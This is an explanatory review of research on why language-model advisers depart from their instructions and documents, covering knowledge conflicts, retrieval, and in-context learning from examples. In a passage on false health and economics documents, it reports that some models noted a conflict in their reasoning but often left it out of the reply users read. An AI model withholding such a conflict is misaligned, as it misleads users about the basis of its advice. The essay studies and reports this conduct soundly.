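# Why language models depart from the guidance they are given, and what this means for their reliability as advisers

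## What guidance, reference material and departure mean

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to reply in text to whatever text it receives. Companies offer these models as general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Many organisations turn a general assistant into an adviser on one subject, such as a university's spending rules, a course in constitutional law, or life with a particular illness. The organisation writes down how the adviser should decide, attaches some documents, and expects the answers to follow both. The answers often go beyond the supplied text or against it. Anyone who acts on the advice has reason to ask why this happens and how much it matters.

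### Building an adviser

A builder can turn a language model into an adviser without retraining it, by supplying text that the software gives the model along with the user's question. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers. A common adviser of this kind is the custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT configured for a single purpose. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* lists its parts, including instructions about behaviour and limits, uploaded files called "knowledge", and optional tools such as web search. OpenAI has scheduled the standard retirement of custom GPTs for 11 December 2026, but the same arrangement will continue in other products. The plugins that replace them can include "skills" that contain instructions and workflow guidance, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's projects similarly combine written instructions with uploaded files, according to *What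 are projects?*

Instructions apply to every conversation and can include worked examples, which are cases shown with the right answer. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* recommends brief samples of acceptable and unacceptable output when an adviser must apply particular definitions or classifications.

An attached document may not reach the model in full, because a model can take in only so much text at once. Engineers measure that text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* gives a limit of 128,000 tokens, roughly 200 pages, of which uploaded documents may fill 110,000. If a single document exceeds 110,000 tokens, the first 110,000 go into the prompt and the rest goes only into a search index. OpenAI warns that these details may change. The adviser depends on retrieval for the rest, which means that software searches the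 document collection and places the passages it finds in the prompt before the model answers. By default, according to OpenAI's *Retrieval*, the software cuts each file into chunks of 800 tokens that overlap by 400, and a search returns at most ten results. The search matches meaning as well as wording, so a question about when we went to the moon can find a sentence about the first lunar landing that shares none of its words.

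The maker and the users disagree about whether retrieval lowers the quality of answers. Anthropic's *Retrieval augmented generation (RAG) for projects* (2026) says the answers are as good as those the model gives with every document in view. The Library Innovation Lab's *Building chatbots for Harvard Law School professors* describes a pilot with half a dozen professors in autumn 2024, in which the search sometimes missed a relevant passage even when the question repeated the passage's wording. The pilot used OpenAI's off-the-shelf tools of that time, and the Lab did not intend it as a rigorous study.

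Besides its instructions and files, a model has stored knowledge, which it learned in training and can use without any document. Papers call this parametric knowledge because it sits in the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) contrasts it with contextual knowledge, which reaches the model through the prompt. A builder can forbid the use of stored knowledge but cannot remove it. The Harvard adviser on constitutional law had the instruction "Do not rely on your own knowledge", yet the Library Innovation Lab found invented cases and fabricated quotations when it tested the pilot's chatbots. One adviser in the Oxford AI Competency Centre's *Oxford GPT Library* answers questions about a guide to teaching videos. Its instructions rule out general knowledge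 and warn that the guide is very often counterintuitive, so the model should first confirm that the document really matches the answer. Whoever wrote that warning presumably expected the model to sometimes give the usual answer instead of the guide's. A complete ban would not make sense either, because the model needs stored knowledge to understand the guidance, such as what a landlord is when it reads a rule about tenancies.

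### Guidance and general reference material

Guidance means the rules and worked examples for deciding a case. General reference material, such as a textbook or a full clinical guideline, describes a field and leaves the reader to find and apply what is relevant to the case. The two differ in how much work they leave the reader. A reader needs only two dates to decide a claim under the rule "Refuse claims that arrive more than 60 days after the purchase". To use a chapter on the principles of expense control, the reader has to pick out a paragraph, judge whether it fits the claim, and work out what follows from it.

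OpenAI makes nearly the same distinction when it advises builders to keep rules and tone in the instructions and use uploaded files for reference. Its *Troubleshooting GPTs* repeats this advice. When an adviser does not follow its instructions, it suggests removing duplicate or conflicting rules, writing steps in the form "When X happens, do Y", and adding one or two clear examples.

Where a text sits does not determine whether it is guidance or reference material. An Oxford adviser on data protection has instructions to refer to good and bad examples of a completed assessment form, and those examples would count as guidance even in an attached file. The same library lists an adviser that helps staff interpret the university's Financial Regulations. Regulations consist of rules, but a researcher with one taxi receipt needs only one clause, and until someone finds it, the document works as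 general reference material. The Harvard casebook is a purer example of reference material, since the student (or the model) has to extract the legal rule from the cases before applying it.

This affects what counts as a departure. We can say what an adviser departed from when it breaks a rule, but this is often hard when it draws a poor conclusion from a textbook, because the book left open which material to use.

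### Four kinds of departure

A departure is an answer that contradicts, adds to, omits or misapplies the guidance the model was given. An invented example, which does not describe any country's actual law, shows all four.

A letting firm gives its adviser a rule. A landlord who wants a property back must give the tenant 90 days' notice, counted from the day the tenant receives it. If the tenancy has a fixed term, the notice cannot expire before the term ends. The firm also attaches a general property handbook, in which 30 days is the usual period. A landlord asks how much notice to give. She will date her letter 1 March and expects the tenant to receive it on 4 March. Under the firm's rule, she must give 90 days' notice, ending on 2 June, or later if a fixed term runs past that date.

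- **Contradiction.** The model answers 30 days. That is the default, the answer that is usual in the field and that a model tends to give when nothing moves it elsewhere. The landlord's is an atypical case, meaning one whose correct answer under the guidance differs from the default.
- **Addition.** The model answers 90 days and tells her that she must use registered post. Neither the rule nor the handbook mentions post. She has no means of seeing that the two halves of the advice have different origins.
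- **Omission.** The model answers 90 days, ending on 2 June, and leaves out fixed terms. Each statement agrees with the rule. If her tenancy has no fixed term the gap is harmless, but if it runs to 31 August she will ask the tenant to leave three months early. She did not say which it was, so the answer needed the exception.
- **Misapplication.** The model cites the 90 days correctly, counts from the date on the letter, and arrives at 30 May. The notice is three days short.

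Misapplication is arguably the hardest departure to catch, because the answer includes the right rule. An answer can also combine several departures. For example, the answer "Give 90 days' notice by registered post, to end on 30 May" contains an addition, an omission and a misapplication, but would look careful to most readers.

Additions raise a further difficulty because builders differ in how much they allow. Oxford's adviser for the Sainsbury Library must decline any question that its documents and a list of named websites do not cover. A set of sample instructions from OpenAI tells the model to reply "No information found" when the document holds no answer. Both sets of instructions require abstention, which means declining to answer because the supplied material does not settle the question. But another adviser in the Oxford library, for exploring metaphors, may help with unrelated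 requests as long as users understand that this is not its main purpose. The remark about registered post would break the Sainsbury Library adviser's rules, but under instructions as loose as the metaphor adviser's it would go beyond the guidance without breaching it.

### How to measure a departure

A single answer is little evidence of which source a model used. If the firm's rule had been 30 days, the answer "30 days" could have come from the rule, the handbook or training. The way to tell is to ask the same question under different conditions.

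To check whether a model follows a rule, a tester can first ask the question with no document in the prompt, which shows the model's default answer, say 30 days. If the model answers 90 days when the prompt includes the 90-day rule, that suggests the rule changed its answer. The tester can then change the rule to 75 days and ask again. A model that now answers 75 is following the text, while one that answered 90 all three times matched the original rule by coincidence. The handbook needs the same test, because an answer of 30 days with both texts in the prompt may come from the handbook or from stored knowledge, and removing the handbook helps to separate them. Chatbots may answer an identical question differently each time, as the Library Innovation Lab found, so the tester needs to repeat each version many times and express the result as a rate.

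The Lab recommends making the comparison informally by asking ordinary ChatGPT and the configured adviser the same questions. Researchers have extended the altered-document test in experiments where the supplied text contradicts the model's stored knowledge. Augenstein cautions that tests on artificial material exaggerate how often models reject a document, and that outright conflicts are rare in the passages that real searches retrieve. Altering a rule therefore shows what a model does when the rule and its default disagree, but not how often they disagree in a letting firm's ordinary week.

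A test of the model should also put the whole rule in the prompt. By OpenAI's conversion, an 800-token chunk is a little over a page, so a rule and an exception several pages apart will fall into different chunks. If the search retrieves the 90-day rule but misses the exception for fixed terms, the model will leave out something it never received. The landlord still gets an incomplete answer, but the search is at fault, so an explanation of how models treat guidance should not count this omission.

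The last step is to compare the answer with what the guidance entails. This is arithmetic when the guidance concerns a number of days and a date. It is harder for ordinary prose, as Waaler, Hussain and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt Engineering an Informational Chatbot for Education on Mental Health*. They built a chatbot on GPT-4 to convey the content of a manual for people with schizophrenia and their caregivers, and they wanted to measure its "integrity", the likelihood that its messages agree with its rules and documents. At first, they counted a response as supported only if every assertion restated the manual or followed logically from it. This definition did not work because the manual is informal and relies on common sense. For example, the sentence "No one is to blame for schizophrenia" can be a claim about causes or an encouragement to be kind to oneself.

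So they loosened the definition of a supported response. It has to agree with the source in tone and intent, and its assertions have to follow from the source, but common knowledge may fill the gaps. If the manual recommends physical activity for regulating mood, the chatbot may suggest that activity could help with symptoms of depression, but not that it cures depression. Three people then rated the responses independently, also giving credit for openness about unsupported statements, and found 3 of 36 acceptable. When a second layer of models checked and corrected each response before it went out, 29 of 36 were acceptable. These figures don't measure how often the chatbot would ordinarily depart from its guidance, because the test began from conversations in which it had already started to drift, and an adversarial program then pushed it further. Scoring departures in other studies takes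 similar judgement, and two teams could score the same addition differently, each with a defensible reason.

### Departures and errors

A wrong answer is not always a departure from guidance. Suppose the law changed last month to require 120 days, but the firm has not updated its rule. An adviser that answers 90 days follows its guidance and misleads the landlord. If it instead answers 120 from stored knowledge, it departs from its guidance but serves her better.

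A model can depart from its guidance and still give a true answer. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) tested models on supplying references under a rule that allowed only journal articles. Without reasoning (intermediate working that a model produces before its answer), GPT-5.2 broke the rule in 74.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 66.0%. With reasoning, the rates fell to 13.2% and 26.0%. Some of the forbidden references were completely accurate, such as the correct details of a well-known paper from the AAAI conference. Such a reference is useless to someone who needs a journal article, so an answer can be right about the facts without being right for the purpose.

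Waaler and colleagues wrote permission for some departures into their rules. They first considered allowing only supported responses, but found this too restrictive. The chatbot could therefore make an unsupported claim if it was uncontroversial, avoided sensitive topics and related to managing schizophrenia. The chatbot also had to say that no validated source supported the claim and advise checking it with someone qualified. By analogy, the registered post might have been acceptable if the model had said that the firm's rule does not mention it and that the landlord should ask. Augenstein lists the general question of when supplied text should override stored knowledge as underexplored.

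### Four views of the cause

There are four views on why departures happen. The first is that stored knowledge sometimes overrides the supplied text, so the model tells the landlord 30 days because training made that answer likely. The second is that the model reasons by heuristics, procedures that use a few cues and ignore other information, including the details of the firm's rule. The third is that the model takes in the rule but fails at rule execution, which means choosing the rule that applies and carrying it through to its result. For example, it may count the 90 days from the wrong date. The fourth is that at least some departures are judgement, and sometimes good judgement. These views differ on whether clearer guidance would remove the departures, and on when the departures make advice unfit for a professional decision.

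## The view that stored knowledge competes with the supplied text

On this view, a model given the letting firm's rule has two conflicting answers, the 30 days it learned in training and the 90 days in the prompt, and it gives the stronger one. Researchers call such a clash a knowledge conflict. A learned answer is strong if the training text repeated it often, and an answer in a document is strong if the passage around it is coherent and confidently worded or if other passages give the same answer.

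The view explains why a wrong answer is so often the default. A model that simply misread the rule might give 14 days or 200, but one with a strong learned answer should give 30. The view also makes testable predictions. Documents should override famous facts less often than obscure ones. And if both answers are present in the model at once, weakening one should make the model give the other more often.

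### Two early results that seemed to disagree

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by swapping names. They took a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", and asked a model whom the US fought in the First World War. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. Their measure, the memorisation ratio, is the number of learned answers divided by the total number of learned and swapped answers.

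The ratio depended heavily on what the model had seen in training. For a version of Google's T5 model trained to answer questions from passages, it was 29.5% on questions from the training set but 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared there. On training-set questions, it also rose with model size, from under 15% in the smallest models to at least 50% in the largest. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) summarizes the study with a single figure, about 47% of learned answers kept across seven models, which hides most of this variation.

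Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, got nearly the opposite result. They had ChatGPT write a whole passage in support of a false answer, rather than just swapping a name. One passage claimed that Néma is the capital of the Kingdom of France and the site of the royal palace and the seat of government. On PopQA, a set of factual questions drawn from the database behind Wikipedia, ChatGPT kept its learned answer only 3.7% of the time and otherwise followed the passage. Across the eight models in the study, this rate ranged from 1.7% to 15.8%. On yes-or-no questions that needed several steps of reasoning, one small model kept its learned answer 44.9% of the time.

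The disagreement seems to come mainly from differences in the quality of the false passages. Xie and colleagues also tested the same models on passages made by swapping names, and the models then tended to keep their learned answers. Swapping names can leave clues to the original answer that a passage written from scratch would not contain. For example, a passage that calls London the capital of the USA may still mention the Washington Monument.

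How much a model relies on a document also depends partly on its training, whatever the document's merits. Longpre and colleagues found that models trained on less relevant passages later ignored passages more often, presumably because the training passages had been little help. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), a model trained with several passages per question had memorisation ratios below 3.6% and 8.5% on two sets of questions.

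Xie and colleagues also gave GPT-4 prompts with one passage supporting each answer. It kept its learned answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% when it saw only false passages. With a passage for each answer, the figure was about 80% for the most popular subjects. The letting firm's adviser is in a similar position, with a rule giving 90 days and a handbook giving 30. The firm attached the handbook as background, but it may reinforce the answer that the rule was meant to replace.

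### The three-regime study

Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, proposed in May 2026 that studies like these disagree because they put models in different situations, or "regimes". If the model sees only a document, the document's quality should matter most. If the model's own answer is also a candidate, the outcome should depend on how firmly it learned the fact. If the task specifies which source to use, that instruction should outweigh both.

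The test used 450 PopQA questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. They fell into three equal groups according to how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page each month. Each question came with one confident false sentence, for example one that named the wrong director. Five models answered every question in up to four ways:

- with no document;
- with the false sentence placed before the question;
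- with the false sentence and a reminder, "You said", followed by the model's earlier answer;
- in a two-turn conversation, where the model's own answer was already on record when the false sentence arrived as a new source that disagreed.

This took 8,970 requests to a model. Another 1,000 requests tested the effect of the instruction on 100 of the questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence.

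| Model | Sentence alone | After a reminder | After the model's own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 94 | 85 | 100 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 98 | 84 | 100 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 80 | 53 | 100 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 70 | 73 | 100 | 51 |

When the false sentence stood alone, four of the five models accepted it almost every time, whether the subject was famous or obscure. The fifth, Llama 4 Maverick, accepted it 95% of the time for obscure subjects and 72% of the time for famous ones. Some of the false sentences were easy to doubt, such as one that named an Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

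These rates include many questions the model could not answer correctly on its own, so they do not measure how often supplied text overrides a correct learned answer. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek V3 answered 40%. When reminded of its earlier answer, Llama followed the false sentence on 83% of the questions it had got wrong without a document and on 57% of those it had got right. The other models showed no significant difference between the two groups.

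Every model except Gemini followed the false sentence less often once it had given its own answer. Claude followed it for 95% of obscure subjects but 72% of famous ones. DeepSeek followed it 53% of the time overall, but the remaining replies didn't all keep its learned answer, since about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer. Reminding GPT-5.5 of its answer in a single message had no visible effect, while putting that answer in an earlier turn lowered its rate of following the false sentence by 14 points. An adviser can easily end up answering before it sees the relevant text, for example if it tells the landlord 30 days and the search finds the firm's rule only when she asks a follow-up question.

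The instruction had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, every model followed the false sentence. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed it in at most 12% of cases, although it was still in the prompt. The comparison is a little unfair, because the second instruction also warned that the document might contain errors. Even so, a simple contest of strength between stored knowledge and the document does not easily explain so large an effect, since neither the fact nor the document had changed. The subject's fame still made a difference under the second instruction. Llama followed the false sentence for 56% of obscure subjects and 27% of famous ones.

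### How firmly the model learned the fact

Jeripity Venkata measured the effect of fame with a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change as some quantity rises. Here the outcome is that the model follows the false sentence after giving its own answer, and the quantity is the logarithm of the subject's monthly page views. If the logarithm is natural, as the figures suggest, each one-unit increase means about 2.7 times as many views.

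The coefficient for GPT-5.5 is −0.376. Raising e to that power gives 0.687, so each step, meaning 2.7 times the views, cuts the odds that the model follows the false sentence by about 31%. Suppose the model follows it 90% of the time for an obscure film, which is odds of 9 to 1. One step up, the odds fall to about 6.2 to 1, or 86%, a drop of only four percentage points. The drops add up for more famous films. Three steps up, at roughly 20 times the views, the odds are about 2.9 to 1, or 74%.

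Across the five models, the coefficients ranged from −0.38 to −0.50, or cuts of 31% to 40% per step. Gemini had the steepest coefficient, yet its rate barely differed between obscure and famous subjects (96.0% and 94.5%). Its estimate was the least certain, and the effect was no longer significant when the analysis counted replies that gave neither answer as a separate outcome.

Across a broader set of models, a subject's fame is a less reliable predictor of whether the learned answer will prevail over the supplied text. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 openly available models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of Poland. In 17 of the models, the learned answer clearly prevailed more often for countries that people write about more. The relationship was absent in Qwen3-32B, the largest model they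 tested. They suggest that a model trained on enough text may learn even rare facts firmly, or that their measure of frequency, which came from general web and news text, does not match the model's training data.

They also found large effects from factors unrelated to how well a model knows a capital. In Qwen3-14B, changing the form of the question, for instance to a sentence that begins "Of course, the capital of", changed the rate of learned answers by up to 95 percentage points (their abstract gives 80). In one mid-sized model, putting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the rate of following the statement from 29% to 93%. Similar filler lowered that rate in some other models, by as much as 39 points. A coherent passage supporting the false claim raised the rate in all 31 models, which agrees with Xie and colleagues, but the increase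 ranged from 1 to 57 points.

The wording of a claim also affects how persuasive it is. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) presented 18 models with false claims in 19 styles. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" and appeals to an authority were more persuasive than average, while claims introduced with "My brother believes" or hedged with "might be" were less persuasive. Some of this is sensible, since a brother's opinion is weaker evidence than a reference book. But models were also unusually receptive to claims in the tone adults use with small children, which doesn't make a claim more likely to be true.

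For professional advice, how often a fact changes may matter more than how famous it is. Research that Augenstein describes found that facts that change regularly are harder to override with a document than facts that never change, and that this difference predicted resistance better than popularity did. If the finding carries over to rules, it is a problem for builders, who often attach a document because details such as notice periods and tax thresholds change regularly. Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect, using the number of edits to each subject's database entry, and found none. But that test was weak, because its questions concerned mostly stable facts and the count included edits unrelated to the fact in question.

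### Memory heads and context heads

If a model's learned answer competes with the answer in the prompt, there should be some sign of it inside the model. A language model processes text through a series of layers containing attention heads, small components that each draw information from particular earlier tokens and pass it on. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) proposed that some are memory heads, which promote the learned answer, and others are context heads, which promote the answer in the prompt. If that is right, switching off the memory heads should make a model follow the documents it is given, and switching off the context heads should make it fall back on what it learned.

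The same work includes a test on GPT-2 XL, a small and old model, in which the prompt contained one passage supporting each answer. The model gave the learned answer 97.6% of the time, but it appeared to copy that answer from the passage that agreed with it instead of recalling it. If newer models do the same, an adviser that says 30 days may be copying from the handbook, and removing the handbook could change its answer even though its stored knowledge stayed the same.

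Later work found that the division of labour between attention heads is less clear. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, studied Gemma-2b, a small model from Google, on questions about capital cities. They picked the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the prompt's answer when the prompt contained a single false sentence. When they repeated the test with a coherent false passage, removal had the opposite effect for two of the four heads. Removing one of these two raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13 with the single sentence but lowered it by 0.17 with the passage. A head's effect therefore depends on the text that the model is processing.

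Removing more heads did not always help more. With a coherent false passage in the prompt, the learned answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the best head raised this to 0.12 and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues think that a change in an early layer alters the input to later heads, and therefore what they do.

Their alternative is to run the model twice. The first run records what a few reliable heads produce, and the second adds a scaled version of that output back in. This almost completely reversed the tendency to follow a false passage, even a coherent one. The result is good evidence that stored knowledge competes with the supplied text, because a model that had lost the learned answer could hardly have produced it again so reliably. The evidence does not support the idea that there is a fixed set of parts a builder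 could switch off to stop departures.

### Closer to professional work

Programming offers a more realistic test than capital cities, because software changes constantly and the documentation records the changes. A function is deprecated when its makers advise against using it, often because they plan to remove it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites an earlier study of eight Python libraries that found deprecated functions in 25% to 38% of the cases it examined, partly because the models had no current documentation to consult. But the 2026 paper also warns that a model may not follow correct documentation even when it has it.

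Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, tested this directly on three small Llama 3 models. They had a model solve a programming problem, told it that a function it had used was deprecated, and asked it to solve the problem again. All three models mostly kept using the function. Naming a replacement did not fix this. When models did switch to the replacement, their code was correct less often than when they had simply avoided a deprecated function, and the largest model often used the old and new functions together.

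The effect of model size is hard to explain purely as competition between stored knowledge and the prompt. The larger models relied more on what they had learned when answering factual questions, as the view predicts, but on programming problems the two larger models followed the prompt more often than the smallest did. This is probably because a model can accept a false capital by copying a word, but to avoid a function it must find another way to solve the problem. It may lack the skill to do that even if it accepts the notice. The models were small, so their rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the difference between accepting a notice and acting on it applies at any size.

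Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested material closer to professional advice. They wrote false documents about health, economics and psychology, in styles that ranged from a social-media post to a scientific article. They used only questions that all five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document, so there is little doubt that the models had a learned answer to override. In a multiple-choice test, the models still adopted the false answer in most cases, and only about a third of responses pointed out the conflict.

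A further experiment embedded the documents in realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. The five tested models, not specialists, rated the documents' plausibility, so it is uncertain exactly how steeply flagging falls as plausibility rises. In the multiple-choice test, Gemini and the two openly available models also noted the conflict with their learned answer more often in their reasoning than in the reply the user would read, which frequently omitted it.

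These documents were false, so following them was a mistake. A firm whose rule is correct wants exactly the same behaviour from its adviser.

### How much the view explains

If current models accept a single clear statement in a document more than nine times out of ten, stored knowledge can't account for many departures from a single clear rule. Augenstein cautions that artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject a document, which also suggests that stored knowledge has a limited effect. It explains departures better when something else supports the default, such as a handbook or an earlier answer in the same conversation. It may matter more, too, when a rule changes often.

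The three-regime study is the most systematic evidence for the view, but it is a single-author preprint with some mistakes. Its safety discussion says that GPT-5.5 followed false sentences about well-known facts 94.6% of the time, but its results give that figure for obscure facts and 71.0% for well-known ones. It also credits Augenstein with a finding that appears to belong to Xie and colleagues, then treats the two as separate studies that need reconciling. Neither mistake affects the main measurements. More seriously, the study never varied the quality of its false sentences, so its claim that quality matters most when a document stands alone depends on the earlier work.

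Nearly all of these experiments also use single facts, and guidance is rarely that simple. A model can copy a director's name from a sentence, but it has to calculate the landlord's date, because the rule does not contain it. Worked examples do not state their rule either, so the model has to infer one, starting from its stored knowledge. Of the four departures in the landlord's case, competition fits the answer of 30 days much better than it fits the other three. The remark about registered post addressed something the guidance did not cover, so there was no supplied answer for it to compete with. The model that told the landlord 30 May had used the 90-day rule but counted from the wrong day, so a weaker default would not have corrected the date.

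## How a model generalises from the examples it is given

Several different rules can fit the same worked example. Suppose the letting firm deletes its written rule and gives its adviser examples of notices it has approved. In one of them, the tenant received the letter on 4 March and the notice ended on 2 June, 90 days later. That fits a minimum of 90 days, but also a minimum of 60 or the usual 30, because a landlord may give more notice than she has to. If the tenant had stayed for over a year, it also fits a rule of 90 days for long-standing tenants and 30 for everyone else. More examples would eliminate some of these rules, but others would always remain, so the model has to choose among them based on what it expects such rules to be like.

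In-context learning means learning from examples in a prompt. The model's weights stay the same, so the examples affect only the answers it gives with that prompt. Before the model sees any examples, its stored knowledge makes some interpretations of them more likely than others. This differs from a knowledge conflict, where stored knowledge supplies a rival answer.

### The Bayesian account

One influential account treats the model as if it used Bayes' theorem to weigh the tasks it might be doing. On this account, a model learns many tasks in training, and the examples in a prompt shift probability towards the tasks that would make those examples likely. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) builds on a 2022 version by Xie and others (a different Xie from the one who tested false passages).

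With two candidate rules, the calculation is short:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of each example

The prior odds are how strongly the model favours one rule over the other before it sees the examples, and the posterior odds are how strongly it favours that rule afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely an example is under that rule than under the other.

Suppose the model starts with odds of 19 to 1 in favour of the usual 30-day rule, which gives the 90-day rule a 5% chance. If the firm requires 90 days, every notice it approves will be at least that long. If it requires only 30, perhaps one approved notice in three will be that long, because some landlords allow extra time. An approved notice of 90 days or more is therefore three times as likely under the 90-day rule as under the 30-day rule.

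| Examples | Odds, 90-day rule to 30-day rule | Probability of the 90-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| 2 | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| 3 | 27 to 19 | 59% |
| 4 | 81 to 19 | 81% |

Two examples are too few to change which answer is more likely, and three are only just enough. If the model's answers follow these probabilities, an adviser given three examples will still answer "30 days" to about 41% of landlords.

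Some examples do not change the odds between the two rules, however many are added. A notice of 20 days is too short under both rules, so an example in which the firm refuses one has a ratio of 1, as long as such notices are equally common under both. General material that does not mention notice periods also leaves the odds unchanged, however long it is. But a refused notice of 60 days could not occur under the 30-day rule, so a single example of one would rule out the 30-day rule unless the model allowed for a mistake in the example.

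The ratio is also 1 when the examples fit two versions of the right rule equally well. If every tenant in the examples had stayed for over a year, a hundred approved notices would not show whether the 90 days apply to newer tenants, so the model would have to rely on its prior expectations.

The table counts every example in full, but Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found diminishing returns in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that matched an unusual outlook, such as a narcissist's. The probability of the model answering the same way rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. A Bayesian formula reproduced this curve if the logarithm of the odds grew more slowly than the number of examples. Its predictions for held-out settings had an average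 correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, although the fit also covered runs where the researchers directly altered the model's internal activity.

Diminishing returns could greatly increase the number of examples the letting firm needs. The natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94 and that of 3 is 1.10, so if each example adds the same amount of evidence, the evidence matches the prior after 2.94 / 1.10 = 2.7 examples, and the firm needs three. If the evidence instead grew with the square root of the number of examples, matching the prior would take 2.7 squared, or just over seven, and the firm would need eight.

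A rule's exceptions may be harder to teach by example than the rule itself. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), which studies how models learn the structure of a graph from a prompt, proposes that more complex hypotheses start with lower odds and so need more evidence. A 90-day rule with an exception for fixed terms is more complex than a plain 90-day rule. If the proposal holds for rules like this, a model could learn the 90 days from a few examples but miss the exception, even if one example included it.

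### Examples that tell rules apart

Tong and colleagues tested how much the choice of examples matters. They showed two of Alibaba's Qwen models pairs of countries and sports, then asked for the sport that went with a new country. The pairs came either from a pool of ten that fitted several plausible rules or from a pool of ten that pointed clearly to one, and the test questions were the same for both. With the ambiguous pairs, the larger model's accuracy fell from 26.5% after two examples to 20.2% after eight. With the clearer pairs, it rose from 42.1% to 60.2%.

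Ambiguous examples reduced accuracy less in a second task, which matched companies with people such as their founders, presumably because the model's default answer was often right anyway. The larger model was right 64.8% of the time with eight ambiguous pairs and 84.5% with eight identifying ones. It was right 94.0% of the time with only two identifying pairs, so more examples did not always help.

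The two pools may have differed in ways other than ambiguity, so Tong and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they controlled the evidence exactly. They trained small models to work out from examples whether the task was addition, subtraction or multiplication, with each answer given as the remainder after division by 17. The inputs 0 and 0 give 0 under all three operations, so that example has a ratio of 1. Most other inputs are more informative because they give three different answers. After eight examples, the average error was 45% when a quarter of the examples were of this informative kind and 6% when all of them were.

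A model's expectations also affect which feature of an example it treats as relevant. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) gave GPT-3 models examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. The models were much more likely to rely on sentiment than on superficial features such as punctuation. An added instruction could change which feature a model relied on, but strong biases were difficult to overcome. Relying on sentiment is usually sensible because people rarely classify reviews by punctuation, but it becomes a problem when a firm's rule depends on a detail that seldom matters elsewhere.

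### Random labels and flipped labels

The best-known experiments on this subject changed the labels, the answers attached to the examples. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 examples of a task, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and replaced the correct labels with random ones. They tested six language models, the largest being GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets, using two methods of obtaining an answer from each model. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all models, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

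The examples still helped because they showed the models which labels were available, what the inputs looked like and how to format an answer. When the labels were replaced with random English words, the examples no longer showed which labels were available, and models that predicted the label directly scored 5 to 16 points lower.

The Bayesian account can explain why random labels do so little harm. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones are correct. Each correct label is evidence for the usual meaning, and each wrong one is about equally strong evidence for the reverse, so they roughly cancel and the prior determines the answer. The account has more trouble with labels that are always wrong, which ought to be strong evidence for the reverse. One of the models that Min and colleagues tested with such labels still kept 92% of the benefit that examples gave it on classification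 tasks. That model had been specially trained to learn from examples, which seems to have taught it to rely on their format.

A year later, *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) flipped the labels systematically. At the extreme, every positive review in the prompt was labelled "negative" and every negative one "positive". The models saw 16 examples of each class and then classified 100 new items per dataset. The researchers scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows flipped examples should score well below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, while a perfect reversal would have taken it to 9.7%. Small models barely changed, and the original GPT-3 models fell no further than chance level.

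A larger model has presumably learned the usual meaning of "positive" more firmly, so on the Bayesian account it must also give more weight to each example. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) again found that flipped labels influenced larger models more, in both base and chat versions. But in the 2023 experiments, instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to carry out requests, made models less likely to follow flipped labels. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while that of its instruction-tuned version never fell below chance. Commercial advisers run on models with this kind of training.

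Even models that learn a flipped rule may not learn it completely. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models predicted flipped labels significantly better than chance, but their accuracy stopped improving even as they were given more contradictory examples. In a simple Bayesian calculation, enough examples should overcome any prior except certainty.

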